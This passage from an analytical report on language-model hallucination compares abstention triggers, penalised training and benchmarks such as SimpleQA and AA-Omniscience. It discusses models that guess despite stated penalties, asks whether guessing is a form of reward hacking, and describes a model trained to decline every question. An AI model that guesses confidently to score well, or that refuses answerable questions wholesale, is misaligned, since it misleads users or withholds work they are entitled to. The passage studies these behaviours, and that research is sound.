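GPT-5-mini's two rows in the later tests show how well it chooses which questions to decline, which the comparison between the two models doesn't. Compared with guessing, it cut wrong answers by 55.9 percentage points and right answers by 5.8. Withholding answers at random until coverage was the same would have left wrong answers to 28.7% of questions instead of 20.8%. GPT-5-mini's decisions were clearly better than random, but about 86% of the fall in wrong answers came from answering far fewer questions. More than half of the answers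 it still gave were wrong, so with c = 4 it would have done better never to answer.

### Objections to the argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis names two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but does not separate them by experiment. The SimpleQA results partly separate the two. GPT-5-mini had the same knowledge in both of the later tests, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when it was instructed to guess. This shows that instructions affect how often a trained model guesses, but not that models learned to guess during training because of accuracy benchmarks.

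*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that benchmarks affect a model's behaviour mainly indirectly, by influencing which models developers release. They shape behaviour directly only if developers also train on them. New scoring rules would therefore need to be combined with training for honesty. The paper also notes that the incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

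Another objection is that models don't respond to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. On school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even at the highest penalty. At that penalty, if a right answer earns 1 point, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question, while one that never answers would lose nothing.

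Kalai and colleagues found that newer models did abstain more on SimpleQA as the stated stakes rose, though still not enough at high thresholds. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, and models may detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in their reasoning. Both results are consistent with the claim that accuracy benchmarks reward guessing. But an open rubric measures whether a model adjusts to the stakes, and a developer may still have to train the model to do so.

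Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with the same kind of penalised reward as TruthRL. Their results also show why a low hallucination rate is a poor goal. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything, so its hallucination rate was zero. On competition mathematics, they trained five versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, each with a different penalty from 0 to 10, and the table shows three of them. Its shares of declined questions are based on the assumption that every reply was a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention.

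| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong after random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 10.7% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 7.5% |

Training with either penalty worked far better than withholding answers at random. A penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right one lost. Raising it to 10 cut wrong answers by another 3.5 points, but also cut right answers by about 25 points. The higher penalty is better only if one wrong answer does more harm than about seven right answers do good.

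Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument altogether. They say that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text and has no representation of what it knows, so changing the rewards can't teach it when to abstain. They conclude that only an external system can eliminate hallucination, by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and blocking those that fail.

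The evidence in earlier sections contradicts the objection's central premise. A model can produce "I don't know" like any other text, and probes on activations predict well above chance whether it will answer correctly. The objection is stronger against relying on a model's uncertainty alone, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it with complete confidence. An external check can catch that error, but it can confirm only facts it has stored.

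Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how serious an error would be, so tests that state a penalty for errors differ from ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". An operator whose system shows users answers marked as guesses needs a fourth category for them, because counting them as abstentions would hide the false ones.

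### Comparing models that abstain at different rates

Some public rankings now penalise wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does the same on a larger scale. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models have no search tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

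A grading model labels each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). In these formulas, c is the number of correct answers, not the penalty for an error.

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. The rate also falls when a system withholds answers at random. In the 1,000-question example, it is 100% if the model answers everything, 26% after random withholding and 10% with the trigger.

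At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but got only 16% of questions right. If we leave out partially correct answers, these figures imply that about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5 at high effort. A user would see about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions from Haiku, compared with 49 from GPT-5, but would have no more reason to trust any particular answer from Haiku.

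Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table shows the leading models on each measure in autumn 2026.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
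| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The most accurate model is not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. We can work out the shares of right and wrong answers from the definitions. Claude Fable 5.1, at its Max setting, answered 68% of questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If a wrong answer cancels four right ones, Carbon scores about 40 per 100 questions and Fable about −20, which is worse than never answering. In the published index, a wrong answer cancels only one right answer, so Carbon leads by only eight points.

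Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its index is no higher than 46, so it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

These results help an operator choose a model for questions that it must answer from memory. They are much weaker evidence about triggers, because the models differ in what they know as well as in when they abstain. The published figures don't show whether a good confidence threshold on Fable would reduce its wrong answers to Carbon's level at the same coverage, because they include only one answer rate per model in each setting.

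Tests of unanswerable questions, such as AbstentionBench, have a similar problem, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on questions with no answer. A test therefore has to include answerable questions too. Suppose one system declines 70 of 100 unanswerable questions and 60 of 100 answerable ones, while another declines 50 and 5. The first looks better on the unanswerable questions alone, but it hardly distinguishes them from answerable ones. Mohamadi and colleagues cite AbstentionBench among several works that found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make models abstain less.

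### Adding a trigger to the same model

Running the same model on the same questions with and without a trigger gives stronger evidence. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. Each model wrote two independent answers to each question and then judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The figures without the trigger are averages over the same two answers, so chance differences from sampling new answers don't affect the comparison.

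The paper reports accuracy and accuracy minus wrong answers, and the other figures in the table are derived from these. The "random" column shows the share of wrong answers that would have remained if answers had been withheld at random to reach the same coverage.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Wrong, random | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 20% | 28% → 13% |
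| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 26% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 25% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 24% | 45% → 37% |

The trigger reduced wrong answers for all four models. Withholding answers at random would have produced roughly 40% to 70% of that reduction, and the rest came from choosing which answers to withhold. The system avoided about two to four wrong answers for each correct answer it lost.

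This is good evidence that a simple trigger can reduce hallucinated answers from strong models. Whether the remaining answers are worth giving depends on c, the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels. With c = 4, a system should show its answers only if fewer than 20% of them are wrong on average, and only Gemini 3 Pro with the trigger meets this threshold. For GPT-5 with the trigger, answering is worthwhile only if c is below three.

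The trigger improved Claude Opus 4.5 least. Opus already declined about a third of the questions by itself, so the trigger may have had fewer easily detected errors left to remove. But when the prompt gave no credit for abstaining, the share of questions Opus answered correctly rose from 37% to 46%, which suggests that it could have answered roughly a quarter of the declined questions correctly.

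The researchers didn't test another score at the same coverage, so the experiment doesn't show that agreement between two answers is the best score for a trigger. The trigger also has no adjustable threshold, needs two full answers and a judging step for every question, and misses errors that the model repeats. Accuracy fell for every model even as wrong answers fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the trigger. But under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, the trigger raised every model's score.

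Şenol's confidence threshold also did better than withholding answers at random on TruthfulQA. Tests that send the withheld questions to reviewers or larger models are harder to interpret, because reviewers and larger models can also give wrong answers, which should be counted with the original model's.

### Separating better answers from better abstention

Developers often release a better model and a new trigger together, so comparing the old system with the new one mixes their effects. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.55 percentage points, even though the kind of selector and the coverage stayed the same. A company could easily credit such a gain to its new trigger.

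An operator can separate the effect of the new model from that of the trigger by also running the new model without the trigger. Suppose the old model gives 240 wrong answers to 1,000 questions and the new one gives 200. With the trigger, the new model answers 700 questions and gets 60 wrong. Withholding 300 of its answers at random would leave 140 wrong answers on average.

| Step | Wrong answers shown | Fall |
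|---|---|---|
| Old model answers everything | 240 | – |
| New model answers everything | 200 | 40 |
| New model, 300 withheld at random | 140 | 60 |
| New model, 300 withheld by the trigger | 60 | 80 |

Users see 180 fewer wrong answers. Of that reduction, 40 comes from the new model being more accurate, 60 from answering fewer questions and 80 from the trigger's choice of which questions to decline. The trigger also withholds 160 of the new model's 800 right answers, so users see only 640.

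For a fair test, the operator has to fix the threshold in advance and grade the withheld answers as well as the ones shown. The operator should also compare the trigger, at the same coverage, with a score that takes little compute, such as token probabilities or answer length. If that score does as well, the extra samples are unnecessary.

The same test works on live questions. Random audits of both shown and withheld answers, like those used for monitoring, also let evaluators estimate what users would have seen without the trigger.

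In live use, a user who gets no answer may ask again, which benchmarks don't account for. Suppose the model doesn't know a fact, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the threshold. A user who asks up to three times then has a 27% chance of seeing a wrong answer. The operator should therefore group each user's repeated attempts at a question and count the groups in which the user saw a wrong answer.
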